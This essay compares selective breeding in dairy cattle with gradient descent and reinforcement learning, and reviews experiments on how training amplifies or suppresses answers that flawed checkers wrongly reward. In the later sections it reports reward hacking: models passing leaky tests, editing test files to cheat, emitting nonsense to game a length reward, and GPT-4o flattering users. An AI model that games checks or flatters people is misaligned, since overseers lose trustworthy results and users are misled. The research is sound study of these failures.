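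The decline in fertility was easy to overlook because it was gradual. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* puts the genetic correlation between milk yield and days to conception at about 0.35, and the heritability of fertility at 4%. Suppose that milk yield has a heritability of 0.30 and that days to conception have a standard deviation of 60. Choosing parents one standard deviation above average in milk yield then lengthens the time to conception by only about 2.3 days in the next generation.

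US breeders rank bulls with an index called Net Merit. The index added longevity in 1994, which indirectly favoured fertile cows, and fertility itself in 2003, according to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*. The new fertility score, daughter pregnancy rate, is the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day period. In *Reproductive status of Holstein and Jersey cows in the United States*, Norman, Wright and colleagues found that both genetic merit for this score and several direct measures of herd fertility had stopped declining and begun to improve since 2002.

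That is too early for the 2003 change to have caused the first improvements. A calf conceived in 2003 would not have her first calf and need to conceive again until about 2006. The earlier emphasis on longevity may have helped, and so did management, since many farms had begun to synchronize their cows' cycles and inseminate on a schedule. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* points out that observed fertility has risen faster than genetic merit since 2000. But it also describes evidence that genes matter. In herds that managed all their cows alike, first-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter.

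### What the index required

Before breeders could select for fertility, someone had to collect insemination and calving dates from thousands of farms in a common format. Because fertility has such low heritability, a cow's own record is a poor guide to her genes, and breeders have to judge a bull by many daughters. For a trait with a heritability of 0.04, it takes about 99 daughters before half the variance in their average reflects the bull's genes. For milk yield, with a heritability of 0.30, it takes about 12.

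Fertility also needed enough weight. If an index contained only milk and fertility, their genetic correlation were −0.35, and each bull's genetic merit were known exactly, fertility would need about 26% of the weight to hold steady. It had only 7% of the emphasis in Net Merit, according to the USDA (2005). The index probably worked anyway because selecting for other traits in it, such as longevity, also improved fertility. Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility in their index since 1994, and *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports an upward genetic trend in their Holstein bulls.

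The fertility score is a proxy too. Until recently it was calculated as if all farmers waited equally long after calving to inseminate a cow. But some farmers wait longer with high-yielding cows, and under the formula that Norman and colleagues describe, a deliberate delay of 20 days lowers a cow's score by five points even if her fertility is normal. In August 2026 the US evaluation began to use waiting periods that vary by herd and by whether a cow has calved before. The genetic trend, which had looked flat or even downward, now slopes upward, according to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026). The council explains that the old model counted some effects of management as genetic. So part of the decline in the national genetic figures may never have happened. This doubt applies less to the Minnesota comparison, because both lines had the same management.

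Cows can also reach a high score in different ways. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* lists earlier ovulation after calving, a womb that needs fewer inseminations, and more obvious sexual behaviour, which helps farm staff notice a cow that is ready. More obvious behaviour helps little on a farm that inseminates on a schedule.

### Traits that nobody measures

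A trait outside the index has a selection gradient of zero, so its average changes only through its genetic covariances with the traits in the index (and through chance, in a small herd). It can improve as a side effect, as fertility probably did when breeders began to select for longevity, or decline for decades without appearing in any report.

Rauw and colleagues think decline is the more likely outcome when selection is strong. An animal has limited energy to divide among growth, milk, reproduction and resistance to disease. If breeders select only for production, the extra energy it needs will come first from traits they left out of the goal. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a meta-analysis in which selection for faster growth in poultry had a large negative effect on immune function. By this reasoning, adding one neglected trait to an index may shift the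 decline to traits still left out. In pigs, for example, selection for larger litters led to more runts and more sickly fetuses, as *Research in Reproduction* notes.

Muir's hens are a useful counterexample because they both lived longer and laid more eggs. Pecking reduced both survival and egg production, so a cage did not have to trade one for the other. The conflict was between a hen's own record and her neighbours' welfare, and it largely disappeared once Muir scored whole cages rather than individual hens.

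### From herds to institutions

These experiments are strong evidence that selection on a proxy can damage a target without gaming, but weaker evidence about how fast this happens in labs or firms. Geneticists can estimate heritability from thousands of relatives, but there seems to be no such estimate for labs. Rauw and colleagues caution that even in animals, estimates of genetic correlations are imprecise and differ between populations.

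An animal also keeps the genes it was born with, so genetic change happens only from one generation to the next. But a lab can adopt a rival's methods within a year, which could make a decline or a recovery much faster. This difference also matters for the analogy between selective breeding and training AI systems.

Breeders can change the goal, and they have reason to because they or their customers pay for infertile cows. Rauw and colleagues estimate that a new goal takes five to ten years to alter genetic trends in commercial livestock. The US dairy industry took much longer to adopt one. Researchers had reported by 1981 that the interval between calvings in midwestern herds was growing by a day a year, but the national index did not include fertility until 2003. No single person or group could make such a change for a whole scientific field, and the people who hire based on publication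 counts are rarely harmed by the false findings.

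## Is gradient descent a form of selection?

The same equation can describe selective breeding and neural network training, although the two seem like opposites. A dairy breeder changes a herd by choosing which cows and bulls become parents, without changing any animal's genes. A developer usually trains only one network, and its parameters change at every step.

Whether training counts as selection depends mostly on the unit of selection. If the unit is the network, none of the change is selection. If the unit is a language model's response, reinforcement learning (training on a reward) is close to selection, with one systematic difference. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is much further from selection.

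### Selection as gradient ascent

The biologist Russell Lande wrote the breeder's equation for several traits in a form that looks familiar to anyone who trains neural networks:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and ∇ ln W̄ lists how fast its logarithm would rise with each trait average. If the traits are normally distributed, this list is the selection gradient β from the dairy example. Gradient ascent on a score U is

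Δθ = η ∇U

where θ stands for the parameters and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Gradient descent on an error is the same as gradient ascent on its negative.) Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, describes Lande's equation as literally gradient ascent.

The main difference is that G, the table of genetic variances and covariances, replaces the learning rate. If every trait had the same variance and no two traits were correlated, G would act as a single learning rate. In the dairy example, milk yield and health are negatively correlated. When only yield affects a cow's chances of becoming a parent, the gradient points only toward higher yield, so plain gradient ascent would leave health unchanged, but selection lowers it. Selection goes uphill, but not by the steepest route, and it can't change a trait that has no inherited variation.

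### Frank's law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison to most of the methods that developers use. He writes any update as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M changes the step's size or direction, the bias b covers changes that don't come from the current force, and the noise ξ averages to zero.

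Frank starts with the Price equation, whose covariance term is a slope times a variance. The slope is the force and the variance is the metric, M. With several traits, M becomes a matrix of variances and covariances, so the product of the metric and the force is Lande's equation again. The within-unit part of the Price equation becomes the bias, and Frank adds the noise term separately.

| Process | Force | Metric | Bias |
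|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness on each trait | Variances and covariances in the population | Change within units |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient estimated from a random batch of data | One learning rate for all parameters | None |
| Adam, a widely used optimizer | The same | A smaller step for parameters whose recent gradients were large | Momentum, a running average of past gradients |

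Frank gets from a population to a single network by moving the variants closer and closer to their average. The slope of a line through them then approaches the gradient at one point. He also argues that the population isn't needed, because the four terms fully determine the update. Anyone who can get those terms another way doesn't need to know how common each variant is.

However, this limit removes the variation that selection needs. In a real population M is the variance, so it goes to zero as the variants converge. With a slope of 1.4, a variance of 0.30 gives a step of 0.42, a variance of 0.003 gives a step of 0.0042, and a variance of zero gives no step. Gradient descent keeps moving because the developer chooses the learning rate. Frank says that something else has to replace the covariances at this point, but with that replacement the analogy no longer involves a population.

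### Optimizers derived from evolution

Grimmer objects that Frank's law classifies algorithms without identifying an evolutionary process that could produce them. He therefore starts with a large asexual population, divides it into small sub-populations and follows their averages. Selection moves each average along the fitness gradient, multiplied by the sub-population's variance V. The averages also drift at random, and the variance of the drift in generation g must be

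W_g = μ²I − (V_{g+1} − V_g)

Here μ² is the variance that mutation adds to each trait per generation, and I is the identity matrix. Any new variance that doesn't widen the sub-populations must appear as random differences between them. If their width stays constant, all the new variance becomes drift.

We can divide the population in many ways without changing how the whole evolves, so V can take many forms, each corresponding to a different optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent fits once we add the required drift, as do several relatives of Newton's method, which adjusts each step to the curvature of the score. Adam fits only after Grimmer alters its momentum term.

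This derivation goes further than Frank's classification because it describes a population whose evolution the equations could represent. But ordinary training doesn't include the drift that the derivation requires, and a developer with one network has only one of the population's many lineages. The derivation therefore shows that an optimizer can simulate evolution, but not that existing training runs are evolution.

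### Random mutations that follow the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, start instead with trial and error. They add a small random number to each parameter of a network and check its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. In the simplest version, they keep the mutated network if the loss has not risen and otherwise return to the old one.

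About half of all small mutations lower the loss, and only those are kept. They all have a downhill component, while their sideways components are equally likely to point either way and cancel out on average. The average step therefore points straight down the gradient. If the random changes have a standard deviation of σ, the average step has a length of 0.40σ, however steep the slope. In a version that sometimes accepts a worse network, the average step is proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent, and neither version needs a population.

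The equivalence holds only on average, and a single run can look very different. In a network with a million parameters, each trial produces about 700σ of random movement and 0.40σ of progress. If the gradient stayed constant, the accumulated progress would match the net random movement after about three million trials.

But wandering does little harm in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and large networks have many of these. Whitelam argues in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (2026) that the number of trials needed to match one gradient step depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. By his formula, matching one step would take about six million trials in a network with a million equally curved directions. With the uneven curvature that researchers have measured in neural networks, it would take between 24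 and 470. This range is a rough estimate because it assumes that the curvature is fixed and positive in every direction.

The match also requires small mutations. Whitelam trained a network with 241 parameters by keeping the best of five mutants whenever it was at least as good as its parent. The average loss over 480 runs followed that of gradient descent until the slope became too gentle for the size of the mutations. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic establish a similar limit in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*. Grimmer considers their result more faithful to biology because it starts from a population-genetics model, whereas Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from physics.

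### What gradient descent lacks

Ordinary training involves no trials of this kind. The algorithm computes each change directly, without producing rival networks or discarding any. A breeder needs an animal that already carries the desired change, but the algorithm doesn't need existing variation. If lowering a parameter would reduce the error, the next step includes that change, even if no network has ever had a lower value there.

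Campbell's summary of selection began with blind variation, but gradient descent is not blind, because it computes the direction in which to change the weights. To use Smaldino and McElreath's comparison, a network in training is like an individual giraffe whose neck grows longer from stretching.

But training isn't gaming either. The algorithm changes the network from outside, and the network doesn't need to represent its score or want to raise it. Developers choose the score, much as a hiring committee chooses to count publications. Gradient descent can therefore cause an agentless failure entirely through within-unit change, whereas in the labs example the failure came only from selection.

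### Pope's objection

Pope (2023) makes a different case against the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He disputes the prediction that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead in ability, as humans did after a long period of slow biological evolution. He argues that the human leap came from a peculiarity of evolution that AI training doesn't share.

Evolution adjusts genomes, and a genome builds a brain that does its own learning. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, assuming two per second. In most species, an animal loses nearly everything it learned when it dies, and the genome moves only one small step each generation. Human culture preserves some of what people learn. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

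AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep what the model learns, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and slightly adjusting the starting point. Pope concludes that forecasts about AI should be based on the details of how people train it.

Others in the same online debate accept parts of this. Answering a question from CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. But he notes that a school of thought associated with Steven Pinker gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. If that school is right, genomes specify more of an animal's behaviour directly and are more like a network's parameters. *Genes did misalignment first* defends the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent by citing conditions, worked out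 by Oly Sourbut, under which the two are equivalent. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists parallels between the two, such as arms races that attackers usually win, but considers some of the closer mathematical ones tenuous.

Pope's argument is compatible with the mutation results, since those compare a network's parameters with a genome and leave out any learning the organism does. The argument is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat human history, but it matters less for Goodhart effects, because either kind of process can go wrong when the score is flawed.

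AI development contains an outer loop of selection, since developers try several training recipes and keep the ones that score best. Pope doubts that this loop uses as much computing power as the final run. But the optimizer's curse depends on how many recipes developers compare, not on how much computing power each one uses. If 20 recipes are equally good and the test is noisy, the top scorer will look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is, on average.

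### Does a shared equation mean a shared mechanism?

The Price equation is an identity, so fitting gradient descent into it can't show that training works like evolution. The mutation results do concern a mechanism, but their agreement with gradient descent is less surprising than it looks. Over a short enough distance, a smooth score rises in one direction and stays level in every direction at right angles to it. Any process that favours higher scores and otherwise treats all directions alike will therefore move along the gradient on average.

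Stochastic gradient descent also differs from mutation and selection in the random changes it makes. Suppose half the examples in a training set push two parameters up together, and the other half push both down equally hard. The average gradient is zero, but each step uses a random batch of examples, so whenever the parameters move, they move in the same direction. Independent mutations would move them in opposite directions half the time. Step size matters too, because a mutation is tested at its new position, while the gradient gives only the slope at the old one.

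What does carry over is a condition for harm. If a small step raises the proxy S by moving the parameters by M∇S, the target V changes by about

∇V · M∇S

The target falls when this quantity is negative, whether M contains genetic variances or learning rates. But the sign can depend on M. In the dairy example, selection for yield lowers health, while plain gradient ascent on yield would not, even though the proxy and target are the same in both cases. So selection and gradient descent can affect the target differently despite sharing an equation.

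### Networks or responses as the unit

When a single network takes one training step, it makes up the whole population before and after the step. Its relative success w is therefore 1, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, and all the change is within-unit.

Now let the population consist of all possible responses to one prompt, with each response's share equal to its probability under the policy. The step doesn't change how correct any given response is, so the within-unit part is zero and any change in average correctness comes from the covariance. The same step is 0% selection under the previous choice of population and 100% under this one, as in the earlier example of a lab that adopts a rival's methods.

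Reinforcement learning partly supports the second reading. The model samples varied responses, some earn more reward than others, and the updated parameters make the rewarded ones more likely. These correspond to Darwin's three conditions. But the accounting alone is too permissive, because any change to a policy would count as selection among responses, even damage from a faulty memory chip. A stricter test is whether reward alone determines how fast a response's probability grows. Under pure selection, the probabilities of two responses with the same reward grow by the same factor.

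### Two rewarded answers

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.4. A and B each earn a reward of 1, and C earns nothing, so the average reward is 0.6.

Pure selection multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If the factor is 2, they become 0.8 and 0.4, while C stays at 0.4. Dividing by the new total of 1.6 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A stays twice as common as B until C has disappeared. Evolutionary game theorists call the continuous version of this process replicator dynamics.

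A language model instead computes a number called a logit for each option and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the logit. Suppose for simplicity that each whole answer has its own logit. Gradient ascent on the average reward changes each logit at the rate

probability × (reward − average reward)

This is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for A and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for B. The logarithm of their ratio therefore grows at a rate of 0.08. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the general formula, which for a single prompt is the difference between the two probabilities times one minus the average reward:

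(0.4 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08

Under pure selection both logits would rise equally fast and this rate would be zero. The difference accumulates as training goes on.

| Probability of C | A and B under pure selection | A and B under gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.69 and 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 and 0.33 | 0.88 and 0.11 |

The update equations in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) give the change in each logit after a single sample. If the model gives answer A, its reward is 0.4 above average. With a learning rate of 1, A's logit rises by 0.24 and B's falls by 0.08, even though B would have earned the same reward. Giving B lowers A's logit in the same way, but the model gives B only half as often as A. When the model gives C, which earns no reward, A's logit rises by 0.24 and B's by only 0.12.

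Suppose A is a wrong answer that an automatic checker accepts by mistake, and B is correct. Pure selection keeps the share of wrong answers among the rewarded ones at 67%, while gradient ascent raises it to 89% by the time C is down to 1%. If A is correct and B is the wrong answer the checker accepts, gradient ascent instead reduces that share from 33% to 11%. Gradient ascent favours whichever rewarded answer the model already gives most often, so it can make a flawed reward either more or less harmful than selection would.

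Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. Li and colleagues point out that the policy with the highest reward after this penalty keeps the ratio of A to B at 2 to 1, just as selection does. But the penalty is often small or absent, and the gradient steps need not preserve the ratio during training.

### Rare answers

The extra factor of probability also makes gradient ascent slow to promote rare answers. If an answer with a probability of 0.001 earned a reward of 1 in the example above, its logit would rise at only 0.0004, compared with 0.16 for A. Under pure selection, the probabilities of both answers would grow by the same factor.

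*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can hurt a player in a game of matching pennies. The player wins by matching an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, a player trained by softmax gradient ascent almost never chooses tails, so the logit for tails recovers slowly. When Hennes and colleagues added an option that always loses, the player's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall for an algorithm based on multiplicative selection stayed constant.

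Changing one line of the training algorithm removes the extra factor and produces replicator dynamics, so whether reinforcement learning passes the strict test for selection can depend on a small technical choice. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) explain a drawback of the replicator version in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. When an algorithm learns from sampled answers, it has to give rare ones extra weight to make up for how seldom they appear. In softmax gradient ascent the extra factor cancels this weight, but in the replicator version the weight remains and makes the updates noisier.

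### Shared parameters and missing variation

A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, rather than a separate logit for each answer to each prompt, so a reward on one prompt also changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues use a known formula that expresses the change in an answer's log-probability as a sum of covariances, one for each training prompt. Each is the covariance between the reward and a measure of how strongly two responses depend on the same parameters. This measure plays much the same role as genetic covariance in a herd.

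Suppose a checker accepts the same wrong answer on some prompts and rejects it on others. Training on the prompts where the checker accepts it raises the answer's probability on all prompts, while training on the others lowers it. In a simplified case, the wrong answer tends to become more likely if the share of its probability on accepting prompts is larger than the model's overall pass rate. This share gives more weight to prompts that are more closely linked through the parameters. With a pass rate of 60%, a wrong answer with a share of 80% would become more likely, and one with a share of 30% would become less likely. As training raises the pass rate, an error that grew more likely at first can start to decline. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own parameters, this influence between prompts disappeared.

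Like selective breeding, reinforcement learning depends on the variation available. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models trained to write programs using tests that some wrong programs can pass. The characteristic wrong programs were already present in the models' output before reinforcement learning, which mainly changed how often they appeared. The paper describes them as "selected, not taught", at least over the length of training it covered, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

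The training algorithm compares a group of programs written for the same problem, so it can favour a correct program only if the model has written one. On problems with fully leaky tests, 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards contained at least one correct program, compared with 98.8% on problems with sound tests.

But because the same parameters produce every program, rewarding one program can also make similar ones more likely, including some that the model has never written. In a herd, by contrast, a gene that no animal carries can't spread until a mutation produces it.

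### Pretraining on text

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words called tokens), and gradient descent then raises the probability of the word that comes next in the text. The model can learn from the right word without having to produce it first.

Suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.001. Pretraining raises that word's logit by 0.999 times the learning rate each time the word appears in this context. Under reinforcement learning, if the model sampled a word and received a reward of 1 only for the correct one, the logit would rise by an average of about 0.001 times the learning rate per sample. Pretraining is about a thousand times faster here because the text supplies the correct word, a variant that reinforcement learning would have to find by sampling. Pretraining is closer to a student copying a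 teacher's methods than to a field in which some labs outgrow others.

We can still describe learning from text as selection if we imagine a population of candidate models. Frank treats Bayesian updating this way, with likelihood as fitness. If one candidate gave the next word a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.25, seeing the word would double the first candidate's weight relative to the second's. But pretraining changes one set of parameters rather than reweighting a population of candidates.

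But selection can enter through the choice of training text. When developers train new models only on older models' outputs that pass some test, the outputs vary, the test selects among them, and the next model inherits habits from those that pass. Pope, who rejects most evolutionary analogies for AI, considers repeated training of this kind one of the riskier routes to rapid progress, because its feedback loops could lead a model away from human values.

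## Experiments that put selection and gradient training on the same flawed score

A checker that accepts a wrong answer rewards it as much as a correct one. Pure selection leaves the ratio of the two unchanged, while gradient ascent tends to favour whichever the model already gives more often. Experiments with trained networks show that the difference between the two methods can be large and can go in either direction.

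### The filter as a baseline

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 5% of the time. If a filter removes all the other answers, these figures rise to 89% and 11%, but there are still eight correct answers for each wrong one.

Li and colleagues use the filter as the baseline for their experiments. For each prompt, they calculate the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, then average these shares over all prompts. If training only filters, this average does not change.

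Pooling the rewarded answers from all prompts would give a misleading result. Suppose the model also faces a harder question, to which it gives the correct answer 5% of the time and an accepted wrong one 5% of the time. Across both questions, 18% of the rewarded answers are wrong before filtering and 31% after, although the mix of rewarded answers to each question does not change. The share rises because the model now always gives an accepted answer to the harder question, up from 10% of the time, so that question counts for more. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a pure filter would have raised the pooled share of rewarded answers that were wrong by 5.7 percentage points.

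### Scattered errors and a shared error

The task was multiplication, with 64 prompts from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. There were only 100 possible answers, from 00 to 99, so Li and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of every answer to every prompt. The model was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 100,000 parameters.

For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. At one extreme, each prompt had a different one, so the checker might accept 17 for 6 × 8 and 13 for 3 × 4. At the other extreme, the checker accepted the same wrong answer, say 17, for every prompt. In both cases the checker made 64 mistakes, one per prompt.

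Before reinforcement learning, the model answered correctly 44% of the time, and 12.8% of its rewarded answers were wrong. Li and colleagues had included a few of the rewarded errors in its earlier training so that it would sometimes produce them. They then ran reinforcement learning ten times with different random seeds. When each error was specific to one prompt, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell to 2.5% on average, and the model ended up 97% accurate. When one error was rewarded on every prompt, that share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84%.

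One of the ten runs, in which the share reached 56%, raised the average to 16.0%. In the other nine, the share ended between 2% and 22%. The median of all ten was 11%, slightly below the starting value. At this setting, training clearly suppressed the scattered errors but did not reliably amplify the shared one.

To find out whether shared parameters caused the difference, Li and colleagues made 64 copies of the starting network and trained each on a single prompt. The number of prompts that accepted the same error then had almost no effect. Even when every prompt accepted the same error, the share of wrong answers fell by nine percentage points and the copies were 96% accurate.

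The copies didn't behave like a filter either, since a filter would have left the wrong share at 12.8%. The correct answer usually started out more common than the accepted error, which gives it an advantage under gradient ascent. But with the optimizer Adam, an error that starts out rarer than the correct answer can still overtake it. When Li and colleagues replaced the network with a table of separate numbers for each prompt, plain gradient ascent lowered the wrong share by up to 8 points, while Adam raised it by up to 16.

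### How prompts affect one another

The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt also changes its answers to the others. Suppose the model passes the checker 60% of the time. On prompts where the checker accepts 17, that answer scores 0.4 above average, so training makes it more likely. Where the checker rejects 17, it scores 0.6 below average, and training makes it less likely.

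In the simplest case, the model answers 17 equally often to all 64 prompts, and the prompts are equally closely linked. If 17 is accepted on 16 prompts, the upward pushes total 16 × 0.4 = 6.4 and the downward ones 48 × 0.6 = 28.8, so the error declines. If it is accepted on all 64, the upward pushes total 25.6 and there are no downward ones, so the error grows.

A model rarely makes an error equally often on every prompt. In the main experiment, earlier training had taught the model to make each error mostly on prompts where the checker would accept it. An error accepted on one prompt had a probability of about 3.3% there and 0.5% elsewhere, so the prompts where the checker rejected it had less influence than they would have had if the probabilities were equal. Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a starting model that made the same error about equally often on every prompt.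 Training suppressed the error even when the checker accepted it on half the prompts, and more strongly than with separate parameters.

### Step size

The size of the training steps also changed the outcome. The table shows the change in the wrong share under Adam, in percentage points.

| Learning rate | Each error accepted on one prompt | One error accepted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
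| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

The shared error did better than the scattered ones in every row. It also did better with plain gradient ascent and with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, except when the steps were so large that training broke down. But whether an error became more or less common than at the start depended on the step size. With plain gradient ascent at the smallest step size, the shared error took over completely and accuracy fell to zero.

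At the three larger learning rates in the table, the model trained with the shared error passed the checker almost every time. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen the same success in all three cases, although the share of rewarded answers that were wrong was about 16%, 73% and nearly 100%.

Making training more like selection did not always help. A penalty for moving away from the starting model pulls the result back toward what a filter would produce. When each error was specific to one prompt, gradient ascent removed errors that a filter would have kept. A strong penalty undid this, returning the share of wrong answers to its starting value and cutting accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

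The results also suggest fixing a checker's shared errors before its scattered ones. Li and colleagues trained a model that made both kinds of error and compared two repairs, each of which removed 64 mistakes from the checker. The model was 98.7% accurate after they removed the shared error and 90.9% accurate after they removed the scattered ones. At a larger step size, the gap grew to 38 points. The model passed the checker at least 97% of the time in all these cases, so the researchers could not have told from the reward which repair was better.

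These experiments used a tiny model, two-digit answers and planted errors, but Li and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism might explain why studies of larger language models disagree. In the study of leaky programming tests described earlier, the wrong programs were specific to each task, and their share of the rewarded programs did not grow during reinforcement learning. In a study by Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues, the model could cheat on any task by editing the file containing the tests, and reinforcement learning amplified this trick. Both findings match what the multiplication results would lead us to expect, but nobody has measured how the errors in either study overlap across tasks.

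### Best-of-n

Best-of-n selection returns the highest-scoring of n answers and involves no training. With a checker that only passes or fails answers, and ties broken at random, it is exactly the filter described above. In the first example, where the checker accepts 45% of answers, at least one of four samples passes 91% of the time. For any n, the passing answers it returns are correct eight times out of nine.

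A reward model gives graded scores, so best-of-n also chooses among answers that would all pass a simple checker. When n is 64, about half of the answers it selects come from the top 1% of scores, so bad answers in that 1% can make the method fail.

*Whether or Where?* looked for such failures in 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 sampled answers to each question. Answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. With one of these six reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 2 programs gave the best accuracy, and choosing from 32 lowered it by 5.9 percentage points. With three others, choosing a single program at random worked best, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 was 8 to 17 points worse. The remaining 59 combinations looked safe for selection from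 up to 32 answers, but samples of that size would hardly reveal an error confined to the top thousandth of scores.

Best-of-n can return only what the model already writes, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. If a model produces a certain exploit once in 100,000 answers, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 64 will contain it, and selection doesn't make the model more likely to produce it next time. Reinforcement learning that samples a million answers will encounter the exploit about ten times, and each update can make it more likely. But Wahi also argues that a method that can find rarer exploits isn't always more vulnerable, because a checker's worst mistakes may be on answers the model gives often.

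*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent difference between selection and gradient training. It compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n and an evolutionary search over prompts, giving each method the same reward and the same number of attempts in simulated systems of rules with known loopholes. In simulations based on real regulations, reinforcement learning found 61% of the loopholes, best-of-n 54% and the evolutionary search 53%. In a set of invented worlds, best-of-n found 61% and reinforcement learning 52%.

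### Evolution strategies and short answers

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models with billions of parameters by a method that looks much more like breeding. In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model and adds small random numbers to all the parameters of each copy. It scores the copies on the task and updates the original model by

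change in parameters = α × average of (Zᵢεᵢ)

Here εᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy i before scaling, Zᵢ is the copy's score in standard deviations above or below the round's average, and α is the learning rate. The update moves the model toward changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. The program then discards the copies and makes new ones.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on how short the answers were, not on whether they were correct. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols if the penalty for drifting from the original model was zero or very small. A larger penalty prevented this. When trained with evolution strategies, the model produced no nonsense even without a penalty, and its average reward was similar (0.89 and 0.92 at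 two settings, compared with 0.87 for GRPO with little or no penalty).

This result is less certain than it sounds. The GRPO averages leave out the runs that produced nonsense, and each setting had only four runs. If evolution strategies failed a quarter of the time, all four runs at a given setting would still succeed almost a third of the time. According to the LessWrong post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, which discusses the paper, evolution strategies also produced a couple of the very short answers that don't address the question.

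A success for evolution strategies also can't count as evidence for selection over gradients, or the reverse, because the update can be described as either. Like the random mutations in the previous section, it follows a gradient on average, here the gradient of the average score in a small cloud of models around the current one. It is also the covariance between the copies' scores and their random changes, which corresponds to the selection term of the Price equation.

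The two methods differ in where they add randomness. GRPO samples each word at random, so it can produce a nonsense symbol by chance and reinforce it if it scores well. Qiu and colleagues' program takes only the most likely answer from each randomly altered copy of the model, so a nonsense string can earn a reward only if it has become some copy's most likely answer. Qiu and colleagues also argue that a trick that works only for very precise parameter values will earn little when the score is averaged over many models with similar parameters, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this smoothing. Even if they are right, it would offer little protection against an error in the score that all those models can exploit, such as a preference for longer answers.

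### Drift under evolution strategies

Later work casts doubt on the related claim that evolution strategies keep a model closer to its original behaviour. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in sequence. Training with evolution strategies produced about the same accuracy as training with GRPO, but after the first task it had moved the parameters 87 times as far from their starting point.

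Most of this movement was random. With only 30 copies, chance alone produces some correlation between the scores and the changes in billions of parameters that have nothing to do with the task. Hoy and colleagues show that the square of the distance from this random walk should be about

α² × number of parameters × rounds / copies

If the scores had been random numbers, 100 rounds of training at a learning rate of 0.00075 would have moved the model a distance of about 87. The measured distance was also about 87.

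The drift had side effects. Training on mathematics changed the model's answers about chemistry far more under evolution strategies than under GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. But its score on an instruction-following test rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), which Hoy and colleagues mention, found more forgetting with evolution strategies than with GRPO in two smaller models.

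Hoy and colleagues did not use a deliberately flawed reward, so their results do not contradict the finding about nonsense symbols. No one appears to have repeated that experiment independently.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI described what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

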